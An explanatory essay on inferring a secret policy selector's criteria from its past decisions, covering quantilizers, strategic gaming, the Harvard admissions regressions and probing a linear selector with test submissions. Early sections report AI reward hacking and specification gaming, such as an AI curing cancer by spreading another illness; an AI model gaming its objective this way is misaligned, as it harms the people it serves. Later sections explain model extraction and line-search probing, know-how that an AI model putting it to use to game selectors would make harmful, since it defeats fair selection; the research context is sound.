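# Reconstructing a Hidden Policy Selector's Criteria from Its Past Decisions

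## Selectors, proposers and the case for secret criteria

A *selector* is a person, official body or AI system that accepts, rejects or ranks policies submitted by *proposers*, who want their policies chosen. The selector's *criteria* are the features it looks at, the weight it gives each of them, and the threshold a proposal must reach. Reconstructing these criteria means working them out from the outside. Selection is *transparent* when the selector publishes its criteria and *opaque* when it withholds them. Selection usually runs in *rounds*, in which proposers submit policies, the selector decides, and the selector then discloses some information, which may be only the list of winners.

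Universities, lenders and search engines have long worked in roughly this way. Using an AI as the selector is newer. In September 2025, Albania's government named an AI system, Diella, as a minister who would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025). The plan has since become more modest, or at least vaguer. In a later speech, reproduced in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Prime Minister Edi Rama said that Diella would oversee the drafting of tender specifications and the evaluation of bids, while humans would still make the decisions. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reported that, about a year after the appointment, the head of the country's procurement agency still described the project as in development.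 Rama has promised bidders complete transparency, so the criteria would not be secret, but firms that want contracts will still have good reason to study how Diella rates bids.

### Why an AI might only choose

Suppose an AI is much better than people at judging what a policy would do, but its builders aren't certain they have given it exactly the right values. If they let it devise policies by itself, it would search every policy it can conceive of for the one that scores highest by its own values. A small error in those values could then determine the result, because the highest-scoring policies will include those whose scores the error inflates most. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarises work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of an AI tasked with curing cancer that lowers cancer rates by raising the rate of some other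 terminal illness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of present-day systems, describes the same mechanism, in which strong optimisation turns small flaws in a measure of success into systematic exploitation.

The alternative is to let the AI choose only from policies that people propose. Hardly anyone would propose fighting cancer with another disease, so the AI could not pick that policy, even if it would have ranked it highest. A small error in the AI's values would then lead to a somewhat poor choice among fairly ordinary policies. This restriction also excludes any good policies the AI would have invented. It doesn't correct the AI's values either, so an AI with badly wrong values would pick the worst policy that people had proposed.

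A further choice is how strongly the AI should favor the highest-scoring options on the menu. *Mild optimization* means aiming for good results without insisting on the top-scoring option, and its best-known form is Taylor's *quantilizer*. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the things a human would be likely to do, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains that this is safe because no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If *q* is one tenth, the expected harm is at most ten times that of a random draw from the trusted distribution. Suppose a menu has 1,000 proposals, one of them disastrous. An AI that always takes its top-ranked proposal will choose the disaster every time if it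 ranks it first, whereas a random pick from the top 100 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely fine, even though nobody has checked each apple.

The experimental support is limited. Carey tested agents on three simulated tasks with a misleading reward, and the agents that maximized the reward gamed it in all three. Quantilizers did better than the maximizers every time, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players on only one task. Carey's theory also limits the guarantee to cases where the ranking errs by overrating actions. More recently, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested softened selection on models that turn images and instructions into physical actions. With 75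 candidate actions, the better settings raised safe task completion by 8 or 9 points over an unsteered baseline of 43.8%. Sharper selection favored actions with overestimated scores, and very soft selection lost most of the gain.

### Why proposers write for the selector

All of this assumes an ordinary menu, and a menu stays ordinary only while people write what they would have written anyway. Once proposers know that a particular selector will read their work, they have a reason to tailor it to that selector. Suppose that tailoring raises the share of disastrous proposals in the menu of 1,000 from one in 1,000 to one in 20. The quantilizer's bound then rises from one in 100 to one in two, which gives little assurance. MIRI concedes that the method depends strongly on the choice of distribution and that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and selection in rounds is effectively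 a repeated game. Tests may also miss the problem. *Embedded Agency* points out that adversaries prefer not to start manipulating until testing is over, so a selector may do well on proposals written before people had heard of it and badly on later ones.

Harmful tailoring is usually called *gaming*, which means changing a proposal so that it scores better without becoming better by the standard the criteria are meant to measure. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so an admissions office might count books, and parents who learn of this can fill an attic with books that nobody will read. The count then stops being a useful predictor, even though the parents have not been dishonest or broken any rules. This is an instance of Goodhart's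 law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people aim at it.

Tailoring can also be genuine improvement. Parents, for example, might respond to the same rule by reading with their children. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) distinguishes gaming, which changes only the visible features, from genuine improvement, which also changes the true quality. A selector that discouraged every response to its criteria would prevent improvement as well as gaming.

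Hardt and colleagues model gaming as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant, who correspond to selector and proposer. Jury publishes a rule for accepting and rejecting submissions. Contestant sees the rule and may alter the submission, at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will make any change that turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury wants its decisions to be right about the original submission.

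The case for secrecy follows almost directly from these payoffs. Say that a cosmetic change costs 0.5. If Contestant knows that it will reverse a rejection, the change brings in 2 for an outlay of 0.5 and is plainly worth making. If Contestant is guessing among five possible changes, only one of which would work, the expected gain is one fifth of 2, or 0.4, and the change no longer pays. Secrecy acts as a tax on tailoring, and with luck it leaves proposers with nothing better to do than write good proposals. Hardt and colleagues report that fear of gaming is often the reason for keeping such rules secret, and that this is a major concern in credit scoring. (Whether disclosure leads to gaming as often as institutions claim is a matter of legal dispute, in which Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, take the sceptical side.)

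One weakness of this reasoning is that people tailor to criteria they have only imagined. Anne-Kathrin Klesse, Jonas Görgen and Emanuel de Bellis studied job applicants who believed that an AI would assess them. The applicants tried to appear more analytical and less intuitive because they assumed that an AI values this most (Rotterdam School of Management, 2025). The University of St. Gallen's *artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* reports the same finding across twelve studies with 13,342 participants, covering both real applications and controlled experiments. People who write policies have more time than job applicants and often have professional help. Still, withholding the criteria seems likely to redirect some tailoring towards a guess rather than stop it.

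The other weakness of secret criteria is that people get better at guessing them. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", since information may leak and outsiders can often learn a rule from its outcomes. They leave open the possibility that good decisions require secrecy in some settings.

### A worked example

A simple hypothetical selector scores every proposal from 0 to 10 on five criteria: savings, growth, equality, emissions cuts and public support. It multiplies each score by a secret weight, adds up the results, and accepts any proposal with a total of at least 6. Proposers see the five scores and the decision, but not the weights or the threshold, which they have to infer.

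Suppose that a regional transport office submits a plan to merge several small bus services into one network. The selector scores it as follows.

| Criterion | Secret weight | Score of the bus plan | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.30 | 5 | 1.50 |
| Growth | 0.25 | 6 | 1.50 |
| Equality | 0.20 | 7 | 1.40 |
| Emissions cuts | 0.15 | 6 | 0.90 |
| Public support | 0.10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **5.80** |

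The selector rejects the plan because it falls short by 0.20. One more point on savings would add 0.30 and raise the total to 6.10, enough to pass. One more point on emissions cuts would add only 0.15, for a total of 5.95, which is still too low. The office could earn the extra point on savings by finding a cheaper depot, which would be an improvement. It could also push a repair bill into a year that the savings estimate doesn't cover, which would be gaming. Either way, the plan would score 6 on savings and total 6.10, so the selector would accept it.

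### What a proposer may want to know

The office might be after any of three things, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

The easiest thing to infer is whether the next version will pass. The weights are harder to infer, but they would let the office work out the decision on any proposal and see where an extra point is worth most. What the selector ultimately values, meaning the reasons behind the weights, is the hardest to infer. The selector may give savings 0.30 because it cares about public debt, because savings are easy to verify, or because an earlier official liked round numbers. A table of weights fits all three explanations equally well.

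*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction mathematically. Its model has one set of weights that measures true quality, another that the selector uses, and a third that applicants estimate from the past scores of people they know. Even a selector that knows the true weights perfectly may use different ones, for instance by putting extra weight on a feature that applicants can easily improve, to encourage them. Somebody who recovered the selector's weights exactly could therefore still be mistaken about what it values. This matters little to a bus company, but a good deal to anyone who wants to check whether an AI selector's values are sound.

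To game the selector, a proposer only needs to predict its next decision. The transport office can postpone its repair bill and win without knowing any of the weights, as long as it correctly predicts that the revised plan will pass. The applicants in Bechavod and colleagues' model also act on partial knowledge. They can learn about the rule only from the ways in which their acquaintances' applications differed. If every earlier bus plan had scored 7 on equality, comparing those plans would reveal nothing about the weight on equality. The applicants leave such a feature alone and adjust the others, making larger changes where the estimated weight is large and the change is easy to make.

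Proposers start with the *record*, which consists of past proposals and the decisions on them, as far as proposers can see both. They can add to it with a *probe*, a proposal they submit mainly to learn from the decision. Machine learning researchers call this a query, and they use the term "model extraction" for copying a model through many queries. Some selectors also give reasons. A *counterfactual explanation* is a reason that states the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. For example, a letter might tell the transport office that one more point on savings would have been enough.

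A proposer uses such material to build a *reconstruction*, a working model of the selector's criteria. The natural test of it is *fidelity*, the share of new proposals on which the reconstruction and the selector give the same decision. Suppose the transport office guesses that all five criteria count equally, at 0.20 each, with a threshold of 6. Its model gives the original plan 5.80 and predicts rejection, and gives the version with better savings exactly 6.00 and predicts acceptance. Both predictions are right, although four of the model's five weights are wrong. The model also gives the version with deeper emissions cuts 6.00 and predicts acceptance, but the selector scores it 5.95 and rejects it. Fidelity on these three plans is therefore two thirds, but the office could have gamed the selector with the savings version and never submitted the plan that reveals the model's error.

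The first two decisions fit both the office's weights and the real ones, but the third rules out the office's weights. Criteria are *identifiable* if enough decisions would rule out every set of weights but one. A proposer can have high fidelity long before that point, and even when the criteria are not identifiable.

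## Inferring criteria from accepted and rejected proposals

A proposer who knows only that one plan was rejected can't tell whether it scored badly on the selector's criteria or merely fell short of a high threshold. Knowing of one accepted plan and one rejected plan is much more useful.

Let w₁ to w₅ be the secret weights on savings, growth, equality, emissions cuts and public support. Suppose the selector in the worked example accepted a plan to contract out road maintenance, with scores of (8, 6, 5, 4, 5), and rejected a new tram line, with scores of (4, 8, 6, 7, 5). Their totals, which proposers don't see, are 6.00 and 5.95.

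The road plan has 4 more points than the tram line on savings, 2 fewer on growth, 1 fewer on equality and 3 fewer on emissions cuts. It reached the threshold and the tram line did not, so its total must be higher. The gain on savings must therefore have outweighed the three losses:

4w₁ > 2w₂ + w₃ + 3w₄

This holds whatever the threshold is, because both plans faced the same one. The true weights satisfy the inequality narrowly, with 1.20 on the left and 1.15 on the right. The transport office's earlier guess of 0.20 for every weight gives 0.80 on the left and 1.20 on the right, which violates the inequality, so the guess must be wrong. The weight on public support doesn't appear because both plans scored 5 on it.

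Each pair of plans, one accepted and one rejected, gives another inequality. Suppose the record also contains the three versions of the bus plan.

| Plan | Savings | Growth | Equality | Emissions cuts | Public support | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road maintenance | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | Accepted |
| Tram line | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | Rejected |
| Bus plan, original | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | Rejected |
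| Bus plan, better savings | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | Accepted |
| Bus plan, deeper emissions cuts | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | Rejected |

Two acceptances and three rejections give six inequalities, one for each pair of an accepted and a rejected plan. The last two rows, for instance, show that w₁ is greater than w₄, because an extra point on savings was enough and an extra point on emissions cuts was not. If no weight is negative, the six inequalities imply that savings carries more than a quarter of the combined weight on the first four criteria (its true share is a third). They set no upper limit on that share, because a selector that considered only savings, and accepted any plan scoring at least 6 on it, would have made the same five decisions.

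### Proposals whose fate is already settled

A proposer may not need to know the exact weights, because past decisions can determine the outcome for a new plan even when many sets of weights fit them. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly which new plans can be predicted this way by an outsider who has a set of past decisions and cannot choose which cases to test. The paper assumes a linear selector, which adds up weighted scores and compares the total with a threshold, as in the worked example.

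Each past decision rules out some combinations of weights and threshold. The remaining combinations form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, one for each decision that still makes a difference. Otto and colleagues call the plans that all remaining combinations would accept the "Yes" region, and those that all would reject the "No" region. Any other plan is undecided, since some remaining combinations would accept it and others would reject it.

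A plan whose scores lie halfway between those of two accepted plans must be in the Yes region, because its total lies halfway between two passing totals. The same holds for any other weighted average of accepted plans. Otto and colleagues show that the regions extend well beyond such averages. A plan is in the Yes region if its scores can be built by adding multiples of accepted plans and subtracting multiples of rejected ones, where no multiple is negative and the multiples added sum to exactly 1 more than the multiples subtracted. Each accepted plan adds at least its multiple of the threshold to the total, and each rejected plan subtracts at most its multiple, so the total is at least the threshold. The No region is built the same way, with accepted and rejected plans exchanged.

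Doubling the tram line's scores and subtracting the road plan's gives (0, 10, 7, 10, 5), a plan with no savings, excellent growth and emissions cuts, and good equality. Its scores total 32, against 28 for the road plan that passed, but it must fail, and under the secret weights it does, with a weighted score of 5.90. One and a half times the road plan's scores minus half the tram line's gives (10, 5, 4.5, 2.5, 5), which must pass and has a weighted score of 6.025. The proposer can infer both outcomes from the two old decisions without knowing any of the weights.

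With a longer record, software can search all the surviving weights and thresholds for the combinations most and least favorable to the new plan. Each search is a linear program, a standard problem that existing solvers handle quickly. The plan is in the No region if it fails even under the most favorable combination, and in the Yes region if it passes even under the least favorable one.

The five-plan record doesn't determine whether the selector would accept a plan with scores of (5, 9, 8, 7, 5). The true weights give this plan 6.90, well above the threshold, but the savings-only selector would reject it. The office can't tell which selector it faces until someone submits a similar plan.

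The guarantee also depends on the selector being linear. Otto and colleagues point out that linear models remain common in fields such as banking, where rules favor explainable methods, and that their results extend to logistic regression. But a committee may well use nonlinear rules. If it had an unstated rule against any plan scoring below 3 on emissions cuts, it would reject the plan that "must" pass, because that plan scores 2.5.

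### When the selector picks one item from a menu

Many selectors have no threshold and choose the best proposal in each round, so a plan that wins in a weak round might lose in a strong one. Each choice still yields inequalities, because the winner must have scored at least as high as every loser. But real selectors are rarely so consistent, and a few inconsistent choices can leave no set of weights that satisfies all the inequalities.

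The usual remedy is to assume that the selector favors higher-scoring plans without always choosing the highest. Economists call the standard version the *conditional logit* model. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the lists of scores of the plans on the menu, and w·xᵢ is the weighted total of plan i, the probability that the selector picks plan i is

P(i) = exp(w·xᵢ) ÷ [exp(w·x₁) + exp(w·x₂) + … ]

where the sum runs over the whole menu. Suppose the three bus plans, with totals of 6.10, 5.95 and 5.80, compete for one grant. With the totals as they stand, the formula gives them probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 28%, which describes a selector that is close to picking at random. If it first multiplies every total by 10, the probabilities become about 79%, 18% and 4%. Fitting the model therefore recovers the weights and the selector's consistency together, as one set of numbers. A selector with weights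 ten times as large is simply a more consistent one, with the same priorities.

To estimate the weights, the proposer looks for those that make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a given w, the *likelihood* is the product of the probabilities that the model assigned to the plans that actually won. In practice one maximizes its logarithm, which is a sum over rounds:

log-likelihood = Σ [ w·x(winner) − log Σ exp(w·xⱼ) ]

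A set of weights does well if it gives winners high totals relative to the plans they beat. Anything that adds the same amount to every plan on a menu cancels out, as the threshold did earlier.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out how fast such estimates improve. Their application is the training of language models, where people compare answers and a program infers what they prefer, but the formula for the choice is the same. For menus of two, their bound on the error is proportional to

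√( (d + log(1/δ)) ÷ n )

where d is the number of criteria, n is the number of decisions and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If the criteria stay the same, halving the error takes about four times as many decisions. Doubling the number of criteria takes about twice as many decisions for the same error. With five criteria, the square root of d/n is about 0.22 after 100 decisions and 0.11 after 400. These are not errors in the weights themselves, because the bound also has a multiplier, and the multiplier grows steeply when some plans can score far above others. One way to see why is that a choice between an excellent plan and a hopeless one would have gone the same way under almost any weights, so it is poor evidence about them.

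Zhu and colleagues measure the error in this bound by how far the gaps in total score computed from the estimated weights differ from the true gaps, for plans that the selector actually compared. The bound therefore covers comparisons like those in the record. If no two competing plans ever differed on public support, the estimated weight on it could be very wrong without adding to the measured error.

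Economists have a longer tradition of inferring preferences from choices, called *revealed preference*. In the classic case, an observer records what a shopper buys at different prices. In *Learning from Revealed Preference* (2006), Beigman and Vohra studied when such a record supports reliable forecasts of new purchases. They found that no finite record is enough if the shopper could have any well-behaved preferences at all, but that learning becomes possible for suitably restricted classes of preferences. The conditional logit model makes such a restriction by assuming a fixed list of criteria whose effects add up, which makes it possible to learn a lot from a few hundred decisions.

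### How predictable courts and legislatures are

The United States Supreme Court is a selector with an unusually long public record. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2017), built a model that predicted decisions from 1816 to 2015, using only information available before each decision. It correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of individual justices' votes. Over the most recent century, it beat a baseline of predicting the most common recent outcome by a modest margin of nearly 5%. The result is dated because it predates language models that can read the briefs.

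Political scientists commonly study legislatures with *ideal-point* models, which place every member and bill on a line or in a plane and assume that members tend to vote for the side closer to them. The basic version uses the votes on a bill to place it, which works well for describing a session that has ended. A new bill has no votes yet, so its proposer must guess its position from its content or sponsors.

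The transport office's position differs somewhat from both cases. A selector with a scoring sheet should be easier to predict than judges and legislators, who take hard, contested questions. But the office is unlikely to have two centuries of published decisions to work from.

### Why one record can fit several sets of criteria

More decisions reduce random error, but they don't help when the record lacks the variation needed to tell rival explanations apart.

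The most common problem is that features are correlated. Suppose every plan in a long record scored the same on public support as on growth, perhaps because voters like whatever brings jobs. The true weights are 0.25 on growth and 0.10 on support. Swapping them, or putting 0.35 on growth and nothing on support, would leave every total and decision unchanged, so even proposers who saw exact totals could not determine the two weights separately. The applicants in Bechavod and colleagues' model, who learn from their acquaintances' scores, settle such ties by choosing the smallest weights that fit. Here they would split the 0.35 equally, giving each feature 0.175. Two groups of applicants with different acquaintances can therefore form different estimates of the same rule, even if each estimate gives the correct score for everyone that group knows.

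A change in the threshold can also mask a change in the weight on a feature that never varies. All five plans in the table score 5 on public support, so doubling its weight from 0.10 to 0.20 adds 0.50 to every total. If the threshold also rises from 6 to 6.50, all five decisions stay the same.

If rejections are unpublished, any weights will fit the record of winners, provided that the threshold is low enough. Otto and colleagues' Yes region shrinks to the weighted averages of past winners, and their No region vanishes, since nothing proves that the selector has ever rejected anything. Features that winning grants share may not reveal the criteria, because the losing proposals may have shared them too.

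Outsiders may also miss a feature that the selector uses. Suppose the selector considers whether the local mayor is competent, and competent mayors tend to submit plans with high savings. A reconstruction that omits competence will attribute some of its effect to savings, which statisticians call *omitted variable bias*. The reconstruction may still predict decisions well as long as competence and savings go together, but an office that raises its savings score without changing its mayor will improve its chances less than the reconstruction predicts.

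Finally, selectors make mistakes, and a single one can badly mislead a proposer who takes every decision at face value. If the selector had accepted the original bus plan by accident and then rejected the version with better savings, such a proposer would have concluded that savings count against a plan. The logit model can account for random mistakes like this, but systematic errors are harder to account for because they look just like preferences.

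Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone cannot rule out any set of wants. They divide whatever produces a decision into what the agent wants and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behavior and any set of wants, some planner connects the two.

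Imagine an official who always accepts the plan with the most savings. Perhaps she wants savings and is competent. Perhaps she hates savings and reliably gets everything backwards. Or she wants nothing in particular and follows a habit. All three accounts predict the same decision in every case, including every future case, so further observation is no use. (Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the agent's behavior perfectly.)

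Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second account, absurd as it seems. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few words to a full description of the sensible account, so the backwards official is almost as simple as the competent one. The habit account may be simpler than either, since it needs only a description of the behavior. They conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about what people are likely to want or how they tend to go wrong, and cannot get these assumptions from behavior.

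None of this hinders a proposer who only wants to win, but anyone checking a selector's values has to choose such assumptions. Most people assume that human officials are roughly competent at pursuing what they want, which seems reasonable. It is less clear what to assume about an AI selector, whose mistakes may not resemble ours.

### Two economists and the Harvard record

Universities rarely let outsiders see whom they rejected and how they had rated them. Harvard had to disclose this information after Students for Fair Admissions sued it for discriminating against Asian American applicants. Two economists serving as experts, Peter Arcidiacono for the plaintiff and David Card for Harvard, received the same data on six admissions cycles.

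Both economists were in effect reconstructing Harvard's admissions criteria from its past decisions. Harvard's staff had rated each applicant on academic, extracurricular, athletic and personal qualities, and the data included these ratings along with test scores, family background, school and many other details. The economists fitted logistic regressions, a relative of the conditional logit for yes-or-no outcomes, to the decisions to admit or reject. They were testing whether being Asian American rather than white carried a negative weight when everything else in the model was equal.

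Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022), in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*, a later paper based on the public documents from the case, estimated the average penalty at 1.02 percentage points. With an admission rate of 5.19%, Asian American applicants would have been about 19% more likely to get in if Harvard had treated them as white. Card, by contrast, found a slight negative effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero, according to the trial court's findings in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2019). His estimate was slightly positive in three of the six cycles.

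The court listed five modelling choices that divided them.

| Modelling choice | Arcidiacono | Card | The court's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | Left out | Included | Consider both versions |
| Recruited athletes, children of alumni or staff, and applicants on a special interest list | Left out | Included | Include |
| Six admissions cycles | One pooled model | A separate model for each | Separate models |
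| Parents' occupation, intended career, staff interview | Left out | Included | Include |
| Effect of race allowed to differ for disadvantaged applicants | Yes | No | Yes |

The personal rating, Harvard's summary of qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness, mattered most. Asian American applicants scored lower on it than white applicants. Using a model of the rating, Arcidiacono estimated that an average Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a strong score, and would have had a 21.6% chance if race had no effect. He concluded that race had influenced the rating. If so, including the rating in the admissions model would hide part of the penalty against Asian American applicants, because the effect of race on the rating would be counted as an effect of personality.

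Card (2018), in *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D*, replied that the rating drew on essays and on the full text of recommendation letters, which were not in the data. Arcidiacono's model of the rating couldn't separate bias from the effect of whatever those documents contained. Card also accused him of a double standard for treating the unexplained gap in this rating as bias. Asian American applicants did better than predicted on the academic and extracurricular ratings, and Arcidiacono had attributed those unexplained gaps to strengths missing from the data.

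Arcidiacono and colleagues answer that Asian American applicants were also stronger on the observable qualities that go with a high personal rating. One would expect a group that is stronger on observed qualities to be stronger on unobserved ones too, yet its ratings were lower. The argument is reasonable but relies on an assumption about unobserved qualities, which the data can't test. Including the personal rating reduced their estimate to 0.54 percentage points, which was still statistically significant. Removing the rating from Card's model made his estimate significant. The rating therefore accounted for much of the dispute, but not all of it.

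The dispute over athletes and children of alumni was whether Harvard had one set of criteria or two. These applicants made up about 30% of those admitted. Card argued that they went through the same process as everyone else but received a "tip" in their favor, which a model can represent with an additional weight. Arcidiacono and colleagues replied that academic and extracurricular ratings counted for less among these applicants, so a single set of weights describes neither group properly. They added that more than 97% of Asian American applicants were outside these categories, and that their estimate changed little when they put most of the special applicants back into their model.

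A proposer whose record spans several years must decide whether to pool them. Arcidiacono combined all six admissions cycles for greater statistical precision, while letting some effects vary from year to year. Card objected that applicants compete only with others in the same cycle, and that Harvard's needs depend on who else has applied. He modeled each year separately and averaged the results, which gave slightly better precision than Arcidiacono's pooled model. The court agreed with Card, noting that the effect of a characteristic may change with the university's interests or the applicant pool.

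Arcidiacono left out parents' occupation partly because Harvard coded it inconsistently. Many parents with low-skill jobs in one year's data would probably have counted as self-employed in the next. Card kept it because admissions officers did look at it, and his yearly models could allow for changes in coding. The court thought that leaving such variables out exaggerated the effect of race. It saw merit in Arcidiacono's decision to let the effect of race differ for disadvantaged applicants, but found that this changed the results only modestly.

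The court called both approaches "econometrically defensible" and combined parts of each into its own model. In that model, the effect of being Asian American was slightly negative, well under one percentage point, and statistically significant only when the personal rating was left out. The court found no intentional discrimination. An appeals court upheld the findings and, according to The College Fix's *Harvard admissions is not biased against Asian Americans, appeals court rules*, stressed that race being correlated with the personal rating is different from race influencing it. In 2023 the Supreme Court reversed the outcome and held Harvard's use of race unlawful, but it did not settle which regression was right.

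The economists could not agree on whether one particular weight was zero, even though they had plenty of decisions to study. Arcidiacono and colleagues' main model used 128,422 applicants and about 350 characteristics, so the square root of d/n is only about 0.05. The economists also had access to internal ratings, training manuals and sworn testimony about how the process worked. Ten times as many applicants would have made each economist's estimate more precise without resolving the disagreement.

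### Good predictions from the wrong weights

At least one of the Harvard models nevertheless predicted decisions well. Arcidiacono and colleagues estimated that if their model selected as many applicants as Harvard admitted, it would correctly identify over 64% of those admitted. Random selection would identify 5.45%, the overall admission rate. They put the accuracy for rejected applicants at over 99%, although their definitions imply about 98%. Overall fidelity would then be about 96%, only slightly above the 94.55% that a model would score by predicting rejection for everybody. The model's accuracy figures also come from a simulation that assumes a particular distribution of applicant strength, because the researchers no longer had the original data.

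Outsiders without access to a selector's internal ratings would predict its decisions less accurately. Arcidiacono and colleagues' model, which used such ratings, scored 0.56 on a standard measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, while an earlier study of elite colleges without them reached only about 0.2. The comparison is rough because the colleges differed, but it suggests that much of a selector's behavior can depend on features that proposers never see.

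High fidelity could not have settled the dispute between the economists, because their estimates of how much race changed an average applicant's chance of admission differed by about one percentage point, and for most applicants by far less. In Arcidiacono and colleagues' model, the weaker half of Asian American applicants had almost no chance of admission, and the penalty lowered their chance by 0.02 percentage points, compared with 6.19 points for the strongest tenth. Two models can therefore give an important criterion different weights and still make the same prediction for nearly everyone, because nearly everyone is far from the threshold.

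The five-plan record shows the same thing on a small scale. An office that believes the selector cares only about savings will predict every past decision correctly, and it will probably keep doing well as long as people submit similar plans. Suppose a school then proposes a safe-cycling scheme with scores of (4, 8, 9, 8, 8). The office expects a rejection because the savings score is low, but the true total is 7.00 and the plan passes easily.

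Proposers can also cause such a change. An office that trusts its savings-only model has reason to push savings as high as possible and neglect the other criteria. It might submit a plan with scores of (9, 3, 2, 2, 3), which the model predicts is certain to win. The plan's true total is 4.45. No earlier plan had been this lopsided, so the record had not exposed the model's error.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this danger can persist no matter how much data one has. In their four-option example, fitting the weights by maximum likelihood and then picking the option with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 on average compared with the best choice, for any number of comparisons greater than one. The estimated weights are accurate for comparisons common in the data, but the top-scoring option may rank first because of an error about something the data hardly covered. A more cautious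 method lowers the scores of options unlike those in the record, and its losses shrink as decisions accumulate.

The transport office could apply the same caution by using Otto and colleagues' test. The lopsided plan is undecided because the savings-only criteria and the true criteria both fit the record, but the first would accept the plan and the second would reject it. The office would avoid the mistake by staying inside the Yes region, but it could then submit only plans whose acceptance already follows from old decisions.

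## Probing a selector with test submissions

To learn anything new, the transport office has to submit a plan whose outcome doesn't follow from the record. The undecided plan with scores of (5, 9, 8, 7, 5) is a good candidate, because an acceptance would rule out the savings-only criteria. Every plan in the record has the same score for public support, so the office can also submit a plan with a different one instead of waiting for somebody else to do so.

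Choosing the cases also makes learning much faster. Suppose a selector compares a single score from 0 to 10 with a secret pass mark. An outsider reading old decisions knows that the pass mark lies between the highest score that failed and the lowest that passed. With 100 decisions on plans whose scores are uniformly random, that gap is about 0.2 wide on average. A proposer can instead submit a plan scoring 5, then one scoring 2.5 if the first passed or 7.5 if it failed, and keep halving the gap. After seven probes, the gap is less than 0.1 wide.

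Choosing the test cases also helps when there are many criteria. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of learning a linear rule with d features. A learner who receives random cases with the correct decisions needs a number roughly proportional to d/ε, where ε is the share of new cases the learner may still get wrong. A learner who picks the cases can manage with roughly d × log(1/ε), under some assumptions about how the cases are distributed. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% therefore takes about 100 times as many random cases, but only about twice as many chosen ones.

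### A line search, one criterion at a time

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, showed how to probe a linear selector that returns only yes or no. They had spam filters in mind. A spammer can open an account behind the filter, send test messages to that account and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek's method, a *line search*, starts from a case near the threshold and changes one feature until the decision flips.

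Suppose the transport office knows that the five weights sum to 1. A plan with the same score on every criterion then has that score as its total. The office tries such plans with scores of 5, 7.5, 6.25 and 5.6, and the selector rejects the first and last and accepts the other two. The 5.6 plan must be a little below the threshold, so the office uses it as a base and raises one criterion at a time.

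The office begins with savings and leaves the other four scores at 5.6. The savings score at which the plan starts to pass, its *crossing*, lies between 5.6 and 10, so the office tries the midpoint, 7.80. That version passes, which puts the crossing at or below 7.80. The office keeps testing the midpoint of the remaining range: 6.70 fails, 7.25 and 6.98 pass, and 6.84 and 6.91 fail. After six probes, the office knows that the crossing is between 6.91 and 6.98. Doing the same for the other four criteria brings the total to 30 probes.

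| Criterion | Crossing | Rise above 5.6 | 1 ÷ rise | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 6.93 | 1.33 | 0.750 | 0.30 |
| Growth | 7.20 | 1.60 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Equality | 7.60 | 2.00 | 0.500 | 0.20 |
| Emissions cuts | 8.27 | 2.67 | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| Public support | 9.60 | 4.00 | 0.250 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | | | **2.500** | **1.00** |

A heavily weighted criterion needs only a small rise, and a lightly weighted one needs a large rise. To turn the rises into weights, let g be the amount by which the base plan falls short of the threshold, and let rᵢ be the rise at which criterion i gets the plan through. At the crossing, the rise has exactly made up the shortfall:

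wᵢ × rᵢ = g, and therefore wᵢ = g ÷ rᵢ

The office doesn't know g, but it does know that the weights sum to 1:

g × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + 1/r₃ + 1/r₄ + 1/r₅) = 1

The sum in brackets is 2.5, so g is 0.4 and the threshold is 5.6 + 0.4 = 6. Dividing 0.4 by each rise gives the weights in the last column.

These figures use the exact crossings, but the office knows each crossing only to within about 0.07. If it uses the midpoint of each interval, it gets weights of 0.300, 0.249, 0.198, 0.152 and 0.100 and a threshold of 6.003, which is close enough for practical purposes. Five more probes, one for each criterion, would halve the intervals again.

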